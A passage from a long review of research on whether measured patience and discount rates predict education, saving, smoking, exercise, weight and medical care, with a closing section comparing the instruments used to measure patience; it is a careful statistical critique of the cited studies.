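How patience compares with grades also depends on whether the analysis is across programs or across people. According to the press release, patience and appetite for risk shape people's choice of education "almost as strongly as their school grades." The results for patience are hard to reconcile with this claim. Across programs, with controls, the coefficient for patience is a quarter of the coefficient for grades when predicting program length, and a sixth when predicting earnings growth. Across people, the ratios are about one-fourteenth and one-eleventh.

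The results across programs are also less certain than they look. The standard errors treat the 3,132 applicants as separate observations, although the data contain only 76 programs. By a rough calculation, using programs as the observations would make the standard errors at least six times as large. The simple relationship between patience and program length would still be statistically significant, but the relationship after controlling for grades and family background probably would not.

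Even so, this is one of the best-designed forecasts in the literature. It used real money and official records, and it measured patience first. Its correlation of 0.08 is close to the median of 0.07 that Bartels and colleagues found with hypothetical choices and self-reported behavior, so self-report can't be the main reason the survey correlations are small. In their data, too, the link between patience and education almost disappeared when they held other characteristics constant.

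The correlation in the Danish sample may be lower because Epper and colleagues included only people who had finished upper secondary school. They could not observe whether impatient teenagers are more likely to drop out earlier, but they cite experiments in which impatience predicted behavioral problems and whether students completed high school.

### Forecasts from childhood

Sutter and colleagues measured the patience of 493 primary school children with real rewards and, at least three years later, recorded which type of high school they chose. Patient children were more likely to choose the academic track, even after accounting for family background, cognitive ability, attitudes to risk and which class a child was in. The relationship did not seem to work only through grades, which suggests that two children with similar marks may choose different schools partly because one is more patient.

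Golsteyn, Grönqvist and Lindahl followed Swedish children for much longer in *Adolescent time preferences predict lifetime outcomes* (2014), starting with a single question about money at age 13. Epper and colleagues cite the study as evidence that patience in childhood predicts school track and eventual education. But a 13-year-old's answer may reflect their home environment, which also affects schooling.

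In the best-known study of this kind, psychologists found that children who could put off a treat did better in later life. IZA World of Labor's *The labor market consequences of impatience* notes that a more recent follow-up found a weaker relationship, but concludes that a large body of evidence still links patience to important differences in behavior.

Some of that evidence does not involve discount rates. According to a research summary by the American Economic Association, Cadena and Keys (2015) found that participants in the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth described in the survey records as "impatient or restless" earned less than others and were more likely to smoke, drink to excess and drop out of high school or college. Parents' education and other background factors explain only a small part of the earnings gap. The description is a judgment about how a person comes across,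 so it may reflect boredom, poor concentration or a bad day as well as impatience. Answers to two money questions from the same survey barely improved Arfer and Luhmann's predictions of who had a retirement account.

A correlation found across many countries may also not show up clearly in a particular place. Kaiser, Menkhoff and Oberrauch (2023), in *Is Patience Malleable via Educational Intervention?*, summarize a study by Falk and colleagues (2018) with representative samples from 76 countries, in which patient people saved more and had more education. They then looked for the same links among shop owners in rural Uganda, using choices with real payments. Patient shop owners saved more. The link with college or university education was in the expected direction but too imprecisely estimated to distinguish from zero. Kaiser and colleagues suggest that going to college in rural Uganda may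 depend more on finding someone to pay for it than on patience.

### Can lessons make people more patient?

All of these forecasts could reflect something other than patience, such as intelligence or family wealth. Researchers can't randomly assign patience, but they can randomly assign lessons that might increase it and then check whether saving increases too.

Kaiser and colleagues collected 11 randomized trials, including their own in Uganda, of lessons that were mostly about money. All the trials measured patience through choices with real payments.

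| Trial | Participants | Amount of teaching | Effect on patience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Elementary school children | 1 hour | None found |
| Turkey | Elementary school children | About 16 hours | Large, and still present almost three years later |
| Bangladesh | Grades 2 to 5 | 14 hours | In grade 2 only |
| Germany | Secondary school students | 4.5 hours | None found |
| Spain | 15-year-olds | 10 hours | Not significant overall |
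| Germany | 16-year-olds | 8 hours | None found |
| Tanzania | 18-year-olds | 11 television episodes | None found |
| Liberia | Young men involved in crime | A course of behavioral therapy | None found |
| Uganda | Youth club members, aged 24 on average | 15 hours | None found after one and five years |
| Tanzania | Adults, aged 37 on average | 21 sessions | In women only |
| Uganda | Shop owners aged 16 to 82 | 4 to 6 hours | At ages 24 and under only |

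Only the Turkish trial found a clear effect across all its participants. Three others found one in a subgroup, but checking several subgroups raises the chance of finding an effect by luck. The average reduction in impatience across the trials was about 0.06 standard deviations, with a confidence interval that includes zero. If the true effect is that size, a randomly chosen person who took the lessons has about a 52% chance of being more patient than a randomly chosen person who didn't.

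In the 2022 version of their paper, Kaiser, Menkhoff and Oberrauch put the average at 0.08 from nine earlier trials, again with a confidence interval that included zero. In one of those trials, adults in the Philippines received eight hours of financial education and eight hours of training meant to raise their financial aspirations. Two years later, their impatience had not changed significantly.

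Age accounts for some of the differences among trials. The estimated effect is about 0.18 standard deviations for elementary school children and shrinks with age until it is indistinguishable from zero for people in their twenties. Effects also seem to fade after about 20 months, although the Turkish trial is an exception.

Even the larger of these effects would raise saving only slightly through greater patience. Bartels and colleagues found a correlation of 0.15 between patience and the share of income people save. Even if this correlation were entirely causal, which is a generous assumption, raising patience by 0.18 standard deviations would raise saving by about 0.03 standard deviations (0.18 × 0.15).

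A year after the therapy, the men in the Liberian trial described themselves as more patient, but their choices about real money had not changed. The therapy's apparent success therefore depends on how patience is measured.

### A day of training in Uganda

The Uganda trial with shop owners is especially useful because it measured both patience and saving, in young people and in adults. Kaiser and colleagues surveyed 1,870 people in 108 villages in early 2019. They invited participants in a randomly chosen half of the villages to a day of financial training that Uganda's central bank had developed with the German development agency. About 70% came. They worked through problems at five stations, on budgeting, saving, credit, business investment and mobile payments. The trainers strongly emphasized long-term goals and the benefits of putting off spending.

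About 15 months later, interviewers phoned the participants and asked them to make four choices about how to split 6,000 Ugandan shillings (worth about $4.60 in local purchasing power) between an earlier and a later date. One of the four choices was paid out. Everyone also received a small extra payment on each date, to make both dates equally convenient. Over 97% said they trusted the researchers to pay.

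The training had no effect on average, but it had a large effect on people aged 24 and under. Young people in the villages without training put 77% of the money on the earlier date, and the training reduced this by 14.6 percentage points. The chance that a young person would take everything at the earliest date fell by 17.2 points, from about 81%. The training also raised the share of young people who reported saving by ten points, from 82%, and the amount they reported saving by about 13%. Adults did not change in either respect.

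Kaiser and colleagues show that the effect is largest among participants aged 16 to 20 and shrinks steadily as they include older people, until it is no longer distinguishable from zero when the sample includes those aged 28 and over. This pattern makes it less likely that the result depends on a lucky choice of cutoff at 24. The trial in Ugandan youth clubs is still a reason for caution. Its members had more than twice as many hours of teaching and were 24 on average, but their patience did not change.

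Kaiser and colleagues reached 1,655 people at the end of the study, but left out 438 whose answers were inconsistent or suggested that they hadn't understood the task. The share excluded was similar with and without the training, so the comparison should still be fair for the people who remained.

### Why saving may have risen for other reasons

Because villages were randomly assigned to the training, the trial can show that the training increased both patience and saving among the young. If the training affected saving only through patience, dividing the 10-point rise in the share who save by the 14.6-point shift in the money choices would give the effect of patience on saving, about 0.7 points for each point of patience.

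The training included a station on saving, so it could have worked in other ways. A 20-year-old who learns to budget may save more without caring more about the future. In an earlier trial with different participants, the same program had increased saving and business investment, as its designers intended. Saving in the Uganda trial was also self-reported, and people who have spent a day hearing that saving is good may be more likely to say they save. The same lesson could affect their answers to the money questions.

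Kaiser and colleagues tested several other explanations. The training did not improve answers to two questions about compound interest and inflation, so the young participants probably hadn't just become better at working out which option paid more. It also did not change their borrowing, business profits or use of mobile payments. Leaving out the few who distrusted the researchers made almost no difference. Kaiser and colleagues conclude that a general change in patience is the most plausible explanation.

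The adults' results give this some support. Adults were as likely to attend as young people, so if a budgeting lesson were enough to raise saving, some of them should have saved more too. But young people may learn more from a day of training, which could change both their saving habits and their money choices without one causing the other.

Saving may also affect patience, because someone with money put aside can more easily wait for a payment. Kaiser and colleagues looked at income and borrowing to check whether the training had given people more ready money, but the young participants' savings, which are also ready money, had gone up. The trial can't show whether saving or patience changed first, because the researchers measured both in the same follow-up.

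## Smoking, exercise, weight and medical care

Smoking has the best-documented link with discount rates of any health behavior. It fits the theory well, since a cigarette is pleasant within seconds and does most of its harm decades later. Most researchers have studied the link by comparing people who are dependent on nicotine or another drug with people who are not.

*Delayed reward discounting and addictive behavior* (MacKillop, Amlung and colleagues, 2011) pooled 64 comparisons between people with an addictive behavior and controls, drawn from 46 studies of smoking, drinking, drug use and gambling. In 48 of them, the group with the addictive behavior discounted significantly more steeply than the controls. There was no significant difference in the other 16.

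MacKillop and colleagues measured the gaps with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. In the 57 comparisons that used the Monetary Choice Questionnaire or another task with many questions, the average d was 0.58. At that size, a randomly chosen member of the addicted group discounts more steeply than a randomly chosen control about 66% of the time. The average was 0.57 for dependent smokers, 0.50 for people with alcohol problems, and between 0.76 and 0.87 for opiates, gambling and stimulants, but the differences among these addictions were not statistically significant.

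Many of the studies were very small. One compared nine people with alcoholism to nine controls. Another had 29 participants but supplied three of the comparisons, one for each size of reward. Two of the four checks for publication bias suggested that small studies with weak results had gone unpublished, and an adjustment for the missing studies lowered the average d to 0.43.

Amlung, Vedelago and colleagues, in *Steep delay discounting and addictive behavior* (2017), pooled studies that had measured addiction on a continuous scale instead of sorting people into groups. The average correlation with discounting was 0.14, which means discounting accounted for about 2% of the variance in addiction. The correlation was larger for the severity of an addiction than for the amount or frequency of use.

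### Why extreme groups differ more

A d of 0.58 sounds much stronger than a correlation of 0.14, but the two results are compatible. One reason is that laboratory studies recruit far more addicted people than a random sample would contain. If p is the share of a sample that is addicted, then:

r = d/√(d² + 1/(p(1 − p)))

When half the sample is addicted, 1/(p(1 − p)) is 4, so a d of 0.58 corresponds to a correlation of 0.58/√(0.34 + 4), or about 0.28. The same gap between the groups gives a correlation of 0.17 if one person in ten is addicted, and 0.08 if one in fifty is. Addicted people are equally impatient in all three cases, but when there are fewer of them, they account for less of the population's variation in impatience.

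The other reason is that many of these studies leave out people in the middle, such as those who smoke at parties. Suppose discounting and the severity of drug use correlate at 0.14 across a whole population, and both follow a bell curve. This is what researchers would find if they compared only certain parts of that population, with equal numbers in each group:

| Groups compared | Cohen's d for discounting | Correlation within the study |
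|---|---|---|
| Heavier-using half and lighter-using half | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Top quarter and bottom quarter | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Top 10% and bottom 10% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Top 5% and bottom 5% | 0.58 | 0.28 |

The last row matches the average that MacKillop and colleagues found. This is partly luck, because drug use does not follow a bell curve and most controls are ordinary people who don't use the drug. But as long as discounting rises steadily with use, comparing more extreme groups will produce a larger d.

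The gap in discounting between users and comparison groups averaged d = 0.61 when the users probably met the criteria for a clinical disorder. It was significantly smaller, averaging d = 0.45, for groups such as heavy drinkers who might not meet those criteria.

MacKillop and colleagues also found a d of only 0.13 in seven comparisons that measured discounting with one to three questions. They attribute this mainly to the imprecision of such short measures. But most of those comparisons came from large surveys that excluded nobody. In the BBC survey, for example, daily drinkers were compared with everyone else, including people who drank five days a week. The difference between 0.58 and 0.13 therefore reflects who took part as well as how many questions they answered.

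Gambling shows a similar pattern. *Impulsivity in Gambling Disorder and problem gambling* reports a gap of 0.66 between people with gambling disorder and controls, again with signs of publication bias. That gap is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.31 if the two groups are the same size. *Delay Discounting in Established and Proposed Behavioral Addictions* (Weinsztok, Brassard and colleagues, 2021) reports an average correlation of 0.22 for gambling measured on a scale, as cited in *Exploring the relationship between delay discounting and physical activity* (Tan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026).

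A clinic can reasonably compare extreme groups to learn how its patients differ from other people, but such a comparison is a poor guide to how well a discount rate would identify the smokers in a town.

### Smoking in general samples

*Intertemporal Impatience Across Mental Health in a Community Sample* (Burghoorn, Roelofs and colleagues, 2026) studied 899 Dutch adults in their thirties, few of whom had serious problems with drugs. Participants made five hypothetical choices between €100 today and a larger sum in a year, and the later sum rose or fell depending on their previous answers. Impatience correlated at 0.10 with nicotine use, and the link remained significant after the researchers controlled for age, sex, education and income.

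Burghoorn and colleagues had also predicted, before analyzing the data, that impatient people would drink more, use other drugs more and gamble more. They found no significant link between impatience and any of these behaviors, or between impatience and a combined measure of alcohol, nicotine and other drug use.

The correlation of 0.10 for nicotine is close to the 0.12 that Bartels and colleagues found for tobacco, and both are roughly what the laboratory studies imply. Adjusting for publication bias lowers the gap between dependent smokers and controls from 0.57 to 0.43. If 15% of a population smokes, a gap of 0.43 corresponds to a correlation of 0.15. The correlation should be somewhat lower in a general sample, which includes the light smokers that many laboratory studies leave out.

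*Designing and Validating a Novel Method for Assessing Delay Discounting* repeatedly surveyed 97 people about their substance use during daily life, which depends less on memory than a single questionnaire does. People with higher scores on the Monetary Choice Questionnaire reported tobacco use in more of the surveys, but scores had no significant link with alcohol or cannabis use.

Some researchers have found no link even for tobacco. *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?* (Story, Vlaev and colleagues, 2014) reports that Khwaja, Silverman and Sloan (2007) found no relationship between smoking and discounting of money. In a representative sample of Danes, Harrison, Lau and Rutström (2010) found that male smokers discounted more steeply than other men, but found no significant difference among women. Mixed results are likely when the true correlation is small. If it is 0.10,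 a study of 200 people will fail to find a significant link about 70% of the time.

### Following teenagers as they start smoking

None of these comparisons shows whether impatience comes before smoking. Dali, Poulton and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Trajectories of delay discounting and smoking from adolescence to young adulthood*, using data from IMAGEN, a long-running study of teenagers at eight sites in France, Ireland, England and Germany. The participants took the Monetary Choice Questionnaire and reported on their smoking at about ages 14, 16, 18 and 22. The analysis covers the 1,668 who took part at least twice.

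In the study by Dali and colleagues, 75% of participants had never smoked at age 14 and 2% smoked daily. By 22, 24% had never smoked and 20% smoked daily. The researchers sorted participants at each age into four groups: people who had never smoked, smoked occasionally, smoked daily, or had smoked before but not in the past 30 days. They then estimated how discounting changed the rate at which people moved between these groups.

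Teenagers who discounted the future more steeply were more likely to start smoking. The rate of starting occasional smoking rose by 7% (95% confidence interval 2% to 12%) for each one-unit rise in the natural logarithm of k (multiplying k by about 2.7), or about 11% for each standard deviation. By a rough calculation, 72% of teenagers one standard deviation above average in impatience would start within eight years, compared with 64% of those one standard deviation below.

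Dali and colleagues found that a one-unit rise in discounting was associated with a 7% higher rate of starting to smoke and a 9% higher rate of moving from occasional to daily smoking. The interval for the second estimate ran from 1% lower to 21% higher, so it just missed statistical significance. They conclude that discounting predicts starting to smoke but not the move to daily smoking. Their results don't support such a sharp distinction, because the effect could easily be the same at both stages.

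The estimate for daily smoking also depends heavily on the statistical model. The model estimates that people smoked occasionally for about a month on average before they either stopped or began to smoke daily, but the researchers saw participants only every two to four years, so they had to infer most of these changes. A separate analysis of how many days people smoked found that steeper discounting at age 14 predicted a larger increase in smoking days by age 22. This suggests that impatience affects more than whether people start smoking.

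Dali and colleagues also found that smoking did not predict later changes in discounting. Average k hardly changed between ages 14 and 18, although the share of daily smokers rose from 2% to 22%, and k was slightly lower at age 22. If smoking made people much more impatient, average k should have risen, unless growing up made them more patient at the same time. However, the confidence intervals for smoking's effect on discounting are very wide, so the study can't rule out a modest effect.

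Dali and colleagues describe a six-year study of 947 adolescents in which steep discounting again predicted who took up smoking, and smoking had no significant effect on discounting. Kräplin, Höfler and colleagues (2020) found in *Impulsive decision-making predicts the course of substance-related and addictive disorders* that steeper discounters tended to have more symptoms of substance use disorder a year later, but the effect was small.

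Withdrawal could also make smokers look impatient, if they take the test while they badly want a cigarette. *Deprivation Has Inconsistent Effects on Delay Discounting* reviews 11 human studies of this possibility. Going without nicotine raised discounting in four of them, though in one of the four it did so only among some participants. The studies that found little or no effect were at least as large, and the review concludes that the effect is "probably small at most." These studies tested short periods without nicotine, so they provide little evidence about the effects of smoking for 20 years.

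The finding also bears on why ex-smokers in the study by Bickel and colleagues discounted much like people who had never smoked. If smoking has little effect on discounting, it is less likely that their discounting recovered after they quit. Dali and colleagues instead favor the explanation that more patient smokers are better at quitting.

The IMAGEN results make it less likely that smoking causes steep discounting, but they don't establish that steep discounting causes smoking. A teenager whose parents smoke and are short of money might have reasons both to take money now and to start smoking. The model of starting and stopping smoking controlled for age and sex, but not for family income or parents' smoking.

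### Twelve correlations with exercise

Bartels and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.01 between patience and exercise, although exercise seems to be an even clearer trade-off between the present and the future. Tan and colleagues pooled 12 correlations from 10 studies of 1,782 people and found that steeper discounters exercised less. The average correlation was −0.155 (confidence interval −0.229 to −0.079), which means discounting accounted for about 2.4% of the variance in exercise.

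The results behind the average vary a good deal:

| Sample | People | Exercise measure | Correlation with discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet users | 419 | Days of exercise a week | −0.05 |
| Online sample of Chabris and colleagues | 326 | Hours a week | −0.08 |
| Daily smokers | 303 | Questionnaire score | −0.25 |
| Older adults | 137 | Index of vigorous activity | −0.27 |
| Body-weight sample of Chabris and colleagues | 126 | Hours a week | −0.23 |
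| Cognitive-test sample of Chabris and colleagues | 103 | Hours a week | −0.11 |
| Women with breast cancer | 89 | Frequency | −0.13 |
| People with prediabetes | About 80 | Steps a minute, from a sensor | −0.22 and −0.27 |
| College students | 78 | Minutes a day | 0.15 |
| Young people | 65 | Activity questionnaire | −0.17 |
| College students | 45 | Sessions in a typical week | −0.41 |
| Women | 12 | Minutes a day | −0.02 |

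Tan and colleagues estimate that about 55% of the variation among the correlations reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. The true correlation in a new, similar population could be anywhere from −0.37 to 0.07. The near-zero result of Bartels and colleagues falls inside that range, so it is consistent with the meta-analysis, but it suggests that the average correlation is a poor forecast for any particular group.

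Tan and colleagues tested only one explanation for the differences, which was the discounting task. The average correlation was almost the same in studies that used the Monetary Choice Questionnaire as in studies that used other money-choice tasks. Judging from the table, the choice of participants seems to matter more. Four of the samples consisted of daily smokers, people with prediabetes, women with breast cancer, and volunteers for a study of body weight. Weighted by sample size, their average correlation is about −0.23, compared with −0.09 for the other eight. Exercise may depend more on patience when people have a particular health reason to do it. But this comparison was chosen after seeing the results, so the difference may be due to chance.

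The meta-analysis does not include the study by Bartels and colleagues, whose 1,308 participants would have made up over 40% of the total if included. A simple average weighted by sample size is −0.14 without that study and −0.08 with it. Tan and colleagues' method gives large studies less weight than this, so their average would have shrunk less.

Errors in self-reported exercise could explain some of the weak results. The only study with a sensor found correlations of −0.22 and −0.27, stronger than in most of the others, but it had about 80 participants, all with prediabetes, so it can't show that the sensor was the reason. The wording of the question also matters. Among the 45 college students, discounting correlated at −0.41 with typical exercise but only −0.23 with how often they had exercised in the past week. One week is a noisy sample of a person's habits, but people may also describe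 a "typical" week as closer to the one they would like to have.

Tan and colleagues found little sign of selective publication, and adjusting for it changed the average correlation only from −0.155 to −0.140. But with 12 correlations, such tests often miss it. Chabris and colleagues reported all their results, and their three correlations average −0.12, but the online correlation changed sign once they controlled for other characteristics.

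Exercise also doesn't feel like a sacrifice to everyone. Someone who enjoys playing soccer with friends is rewarded the same evening, so even a very impatient person could play every week. The link between patience and exercise should therefore be weaker in a sample that mixes people who love exercise with people who hate it than in one made up only of people who hate it. Tan and colleagues could not test this, but they cite an experiment in which immediate rewards for physical activity worked better for steep discounters. One would expect that result if the long wait for health benefits was part of what had discouraged them from exercising.

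### Body weight

In a 2016 review of research on diet and weight, Barlow and colleagues found that most studies linked steeper discounting to unhealthy diets or excess weight. A count of positive studies doesn't show how large the link is. Tan and colleagues cite a meta-analysis from the same year that found a gap in discounting of 0.43 standard deviations between people with overweight or obesity and controls. With a gap that size, a randomly chosen person from the heavier group would discount more steeply than a randomly chosen control about 62% of the time.

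That gap corresponds to a correlation of about 0.21 in a sample with groups of equal size. Bartels and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.09 for avoiding excess weight in their general sample. Excess weight is common, so rarity can't explain the difference the way it can for heroin addiction. Some of the difference may come from recruiting people at the extremes of weight, as in the body-weight study by Chabris and colleagues.

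The link between BMI and taking the earlier payment was also weak in the BBC survey. A difference of ten BMI points, or about 68 pounds for a person five feet nine inches tall, went with a difference of about six percentage points in the chance of taking the earlier payment.

The result also depends on how researchers estimate discounting. Tan and colleagues report that a 2019 review of discounting and obesity found positive links more often in studies that used real rewards or otherwise followed recommended methods. If so, studies with weaker methods may understate the link.

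### Vaccinations, check-ups and prescriptions

The evidence on medical care is thinner. Story and colleagues describe a study in which Chapman and Coups asked people to make choices about delaying a parking fine and recorded whether they accepted a free flu vaccination. Of those who didn't discount the fine at all, 45% accepted the vaccination, compared with 29% of those who preferred to pay later, as a conventional discounter would. The vaccine was free, so price can't explain the difference.

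Most participants (83%) did not significantly discount the fine. If the other 17% all discounted it in the usual way, the difference of 16 percentage points corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.12 between discounting the fine and accepting the vaccine. People may also discount losses, such as a fine, differently from the gains used in most money-choice tasks.

For other kinds of care, the main evidence comes from self-reports in the surveys of many behaviors. The link with discount rates is weak for routine check-ups, inconsistent for dental visits and the opposite of what was predicted for prescriptions. Neither Bartels and colleagues nor Chabris and colleagues used dental or pharmacy records, which would show whether people went to the appointment or collected the medicine.

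Use of medical care is hard to interpret as a measure of patience because it also depends on how sick people are. Someone in pain may see a dentist this week because he wants relief now. Taking a prescribed medicine can be far-sighted when it lowers blood pressure and has no noticeable effect today, but a painkiller relieves pain within the hour. A survey question that covers both kinds of medicine will make any link with patience harder to detect.

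Illness may also affect the discount rate itself. Story and colleagues cite surveys in the United States and the Netherlands in which people who reported worse health discounted money slightly more steeply. In a South African study, however, both the healthiest and the sickest people discounted more steeply than those in average health. The researchers suggested that the sickest people urgently needed money for treatment. Choosing the earlier payment could then be a way to pay for medical care, but the questionnaire would score it as impatience.

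## Which way of measuring patience predicts best

The weak correlations so far could be partly the fault of the instrument. Most researchers used a list of money choices, and another method might separate patient people from impatient ones more accurately. These are the main options:

| Instrument | What the participant does | What number comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed choice list | Chooses between a sooner and a later sum in a preset series | A count of patient choices, or a discount rate from the point where the person switches |
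| Matching | Fills in the later sum that would be as good as a given sum now | A discount rate from that one amount |
| Adaptive task | Makes choices that depend on the previous answers | A discount rate from a range that narrows with each answer |
| Convex time budget | Divides money between two dates | Estimates of steady discounting, present bias and how fast extra dollars lose value |
| Self-rating | Places himself or herself on a scale, such as 0 to 10 | The rating |

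Matching gives an exact point of indifference. Someone who says that $400 in a year is as good as $300 today has a k of (400/300 − 1)/365, or about 0.0009. A choice list only shows that the point lies between two offers. In an adaptive task, each answer can halve the remaining range, so five answers can sort people into 32 groups. But one careless early answer puts all the later questions in the wrong part of the range.

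This kind of precision doesn't guarantee better predictions. To find out which measure predicts best, researchers have to give several to the same people, or to similar people, and compare how well each one predicts the same behaviors.

### Four measures on 1,069 truck drivers

Burks, Carpenter and colleagues (2011), in *Which Measures of Time Preference Best Predict Outcomes?*, tested four measures of patience on 1,069 trainee truck drivers at a large company in the American Midwest. The first two measures came from 28 choices between $80 later and $45 to $75 sooner. The sooner payment came the same day in half of the choices and after two days in the rest, so the researchers could separate present bias (β) from steady discounting (δ).

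Suppose a driver values $60 in two days the same as $80 in 30 days. The extra 28 days reduce the value by a quarter, so δ^28 = 0.75 and δ is about 0.990 a day. The driver also values $65 today the same as $80 in five days. Five days of discounting at that rate would reduce the $80 only to about $76, so β is 65/76, or about 0.86.

The third measure was an adult version of the experiments in which children can have one treat now or two later. Drivers earned $5 for sitting at a computer for ten minutes with nothing to do. They could shorten the wait by clicking a red button up to three times, at a cost of $1 a click. The fourth measure was a six-question survey scale.

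Most of the outcomes came from company records. Burks and colleagues used motel reservations to identify which trainees smoked, and the employer collected the trainees' credit scores. The researchers also recorded who left within a year, who didn't finish training, and who quit without notice. Two-thirds left within the year, although anyone who did owed the company $3,500 to $5,000 for the training.

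The table shows how many standard deviations each outcome changes when a measure rises by one standard deviation. All four measures are in the same equation, along with age, cognitive ability, income and other characteristics. Asterisks mark results significant at the 5% level.

| Outcome | β (higher means less present bias) | δ (higher means more patient) | Red-button clicks | Survey scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
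| Smoking | −0.10* | −0.09* | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| Credit score | 0.02 | 0.12* | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Body mass index | 0.02 | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Leaving for any reason | −0.07 | 0.03 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Not finishing training | −0.08* | −0.07* | −0.02 | 0.05* |
| Leaving without notice | 0.04 | −0.10* | −0.04 | −0.01 |

Burks and colleagues conclude that β (present bias) and δ (steady discounting) predict best, especially together. But their effects are only about a tenth of a standard deviation, and neither predicted body mass index. Credit scores were related to steady discounting but not to present bias, although Meier and Sprenger had linked present bias to credit card debt. Burks and colleagues see no contradiction, because debt doesn't necessarily lower the score of someone who pays on time.

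The comparison was also uneven, because β and δ are two numbers and each of the other measures was only one. When Burks and colleagues estimated a single discount factor from the same 28 choices, it still predicted smoking, credit scores and leaving without notice. Separating out present bias let them predict only one more outcome at the 5% level, failure to finish training.

The two rival measures had little chance of predicting well because most drivers got the same score on them. Three-quarters never clicked the red button. On the survey scale, only the answer "very often" counted, and 85% of drivers never gave it. The scale is also a doubtful measure of patience, since its questions are about problems such as fidgeting, forgetting appointments and having trouble with tasks that require organization. The red button predicted better when the researchers recorded only whether a driver had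 clicked at all. Drivers who clicked were more likely to smoke, and the effect was about as large as those of β and δ.

The measures were only weakly related. Waiting the full ten minutes had a correlation of about 0.07 with β and with δ, so a driver who looks patient on one measure may well look impatient on another.

### Dividing money between two dates

Some economists object to how researchers calculate discount rates from choice lists. The usual calculation assumes that $20 is exactly twice as good as $10, but the second $10 may be worth less to a person than the first. A simple way to allow for this is to value x dollars at x^α, where α is 1 if every dollar counts equally and lower if extra dollars count for less. For someone who finds $15 today as good as $20 in a year:

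15^α = δ × 20^α

δ = (15/20)^α

If α is 1, δ is 0.75 and the annual discount rate is 33%. If α is 0.55, δ is about 0.85 and the rate is 17%. Ignoring the declining value of extra dollars therefore makes people look less patient than they are.

Researchers can estimate α by adding choices between gambles, because people who get less from extra dollars should avoid risk. They can also use a convex time budget, because such people should prefer some money on each date to all of it on one. (The same format works with hours of unpleasant work in place of money.)

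*On Measuring Time Preferences* (Andreoni, Kuhn and Sprenger, 2013) compared the two approaches in 64 students and analyzed data from 58 of them. Each student completed choice lists, gambles and convex budgets. On one line of a convex budget, students could take $19 today, $20 in five weeks, or one of four mixtures, such as $11.40 today and $8 in five weeks. The choice lists used the same dates and interest rates but offered no mixtures.

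The gambles gave an α of 0.55, while the convex budgets gave 0.95, which is close to treating every dollar equally. This difference greatly affected prediction. Individual estimates from the choice lists and gambles correctly predicted only 16% of decisions in the convex budgets, about as many as random guessing among six options would. Estimates from the convex budgets correctly predicted 86% of the answers on the choice lists, almost as many as the 89% for estimates fitted to those answers.

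Andreoni and colleagues then used both sets of estimates to predict answers that had not gone into either. In an auction that rewarded honest answers, students stated the smallest amount they would accept on top of their earlier payment instead of an extra $25 in their later one. Predictions from the convex budgets were significantly related to these answers, but predictions from the choice lists and gambles were not. The convex budgets also did better on two hypothetical questions about $20, although one of those results was significant only at the 10% level.

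The gambles seem to have caused most of the problem. Responses to the gambles implied that students would want to split the money, but 88% of the allocations put all of it on one date, and 35 of the 58 students never split it. For those 35, a convex budget provides about the same information as a choice list. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against correcting a choice list with gambles than against the list itself.

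Andreoni and colleagues also tested only choices about money that students made in the same session, and they describe predicting behavior outside the experiment as an essential test still to be done. Epper and colleagues used the same format with Danish teenagers and found only a weak link with their choice of program, so the format alone does not guarantee strong predictions.

### Filling in an amount, or answering tailored questions

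Matching predicts behavior worse than choices do, although it is quick and precise. In a pilot study reported in *Assessing patience and predictivity validity for mixed sign intertemporal choices*, Mansell, Li and Hardisty (2024) gave 3,200 people both kinds of question. People who were patient on one tended to be patient on the other, but their matching answers correlated much less with their reported behavior than their choices did.

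One of the three researchers had found the same pattern in a smaller experiment with other colleagues. They randomly assigned Mechanical Turk users to matching, a fixed choice list, or an adaptive choice task, and analyzed the answers of 276 people. Correlations with real-world outcomes averaged about 0.18 for the two choice-based methods and 0.10 for matching. Only the choice-based methods significantly predicted tobacco use.

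Matching fit the hyperbolic formula better but predicted behavior less well, so a good fit doesn't guarantee good predictions. People may find it hard to name an amount with nothing to compare it to, which would add error to their answers.

The adaptive task in this experiment had no clear advantage over the fixed list in predicting behavior. It first offered a choice between $300 now and $7,600 in six months, then halved the range after each answer. The survey took a median of 10.6 minutes with the adaptive task and 7.8 with the list, and 10% of participants dropped out, compared with 3% with the list. The adaptive task asked ten questions for each delay, so a version with fewer questions might avoid these problems.

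Choice lists have a weakness too, because the offers influence the answers. When the researchers included later sums as high as $85,000, people gave higher discount rates on the choices than on matching questions, but when the maximum was $10,000, they gave lower ones. Participants may take a very large offer as a sign that asking for a lot is reasonable. This is a serious problem for measuring the level of a discount rate, but less of one for ranking people, as long as the offers shift everyone's answers in about the same way.

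### Choices that mix gains and losses

Smoking and exercise both mix gains with losses, but most money-choice tasks offer only gains. Mansell and colleagues reviewed 100 papers that related such tasks to real-world behavior and found that 93 used only gains. They suspected that this mismatch was one reason for the low correlations and tested the idea in a preregistered study of about 7,000 people.

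Each person answered one of four versions of the same 17 choices. In the standard version, a typical choice was $50 today or $100 in three months. For the second version, the researchers subtracted $25 today from both options, so people chose between receiving $25 today and paying $25 today to receive $100 in three months. The other two versions reversed all the gains and losses. If every dollar counts equally, changing both options by the same $25 should not affect anyone's choice.

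| Version | Average number of patient choices out of 17 | Average time taken | Behaviors it predicted significantly worse than the standard version did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains only | 10.3 | 37 seconds | |
| Loss now, gain later | 11.3 | 53 seconds | 4 of 17 |
| Losses only | 13.7 | 42 seconds | 2 of 17 |
| Gain now, loss later | 13.5 | 70 seconds | 9 of 17 |

None of the alternatives significantly outperformed the standard version for any behavior. People who made more patient choices on the version with a loss now and a gain later reported slightly less exercise, even though that version should have suited exercise especially well. Even the standard version had an average correlation of only 0.11 with the 17 behaviors, all of them self-reported.

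Mansell and colleagues think the standard version may have done well because it is easier to understand. People answered it faster and contradicted themselves less often. Some people who saw the versions with large, delayed losses seemed to mistake losses for gains. The researchers excluded those people and others whose answers were too inconsistent, but less obvious confusion could still have weakened the correlations.

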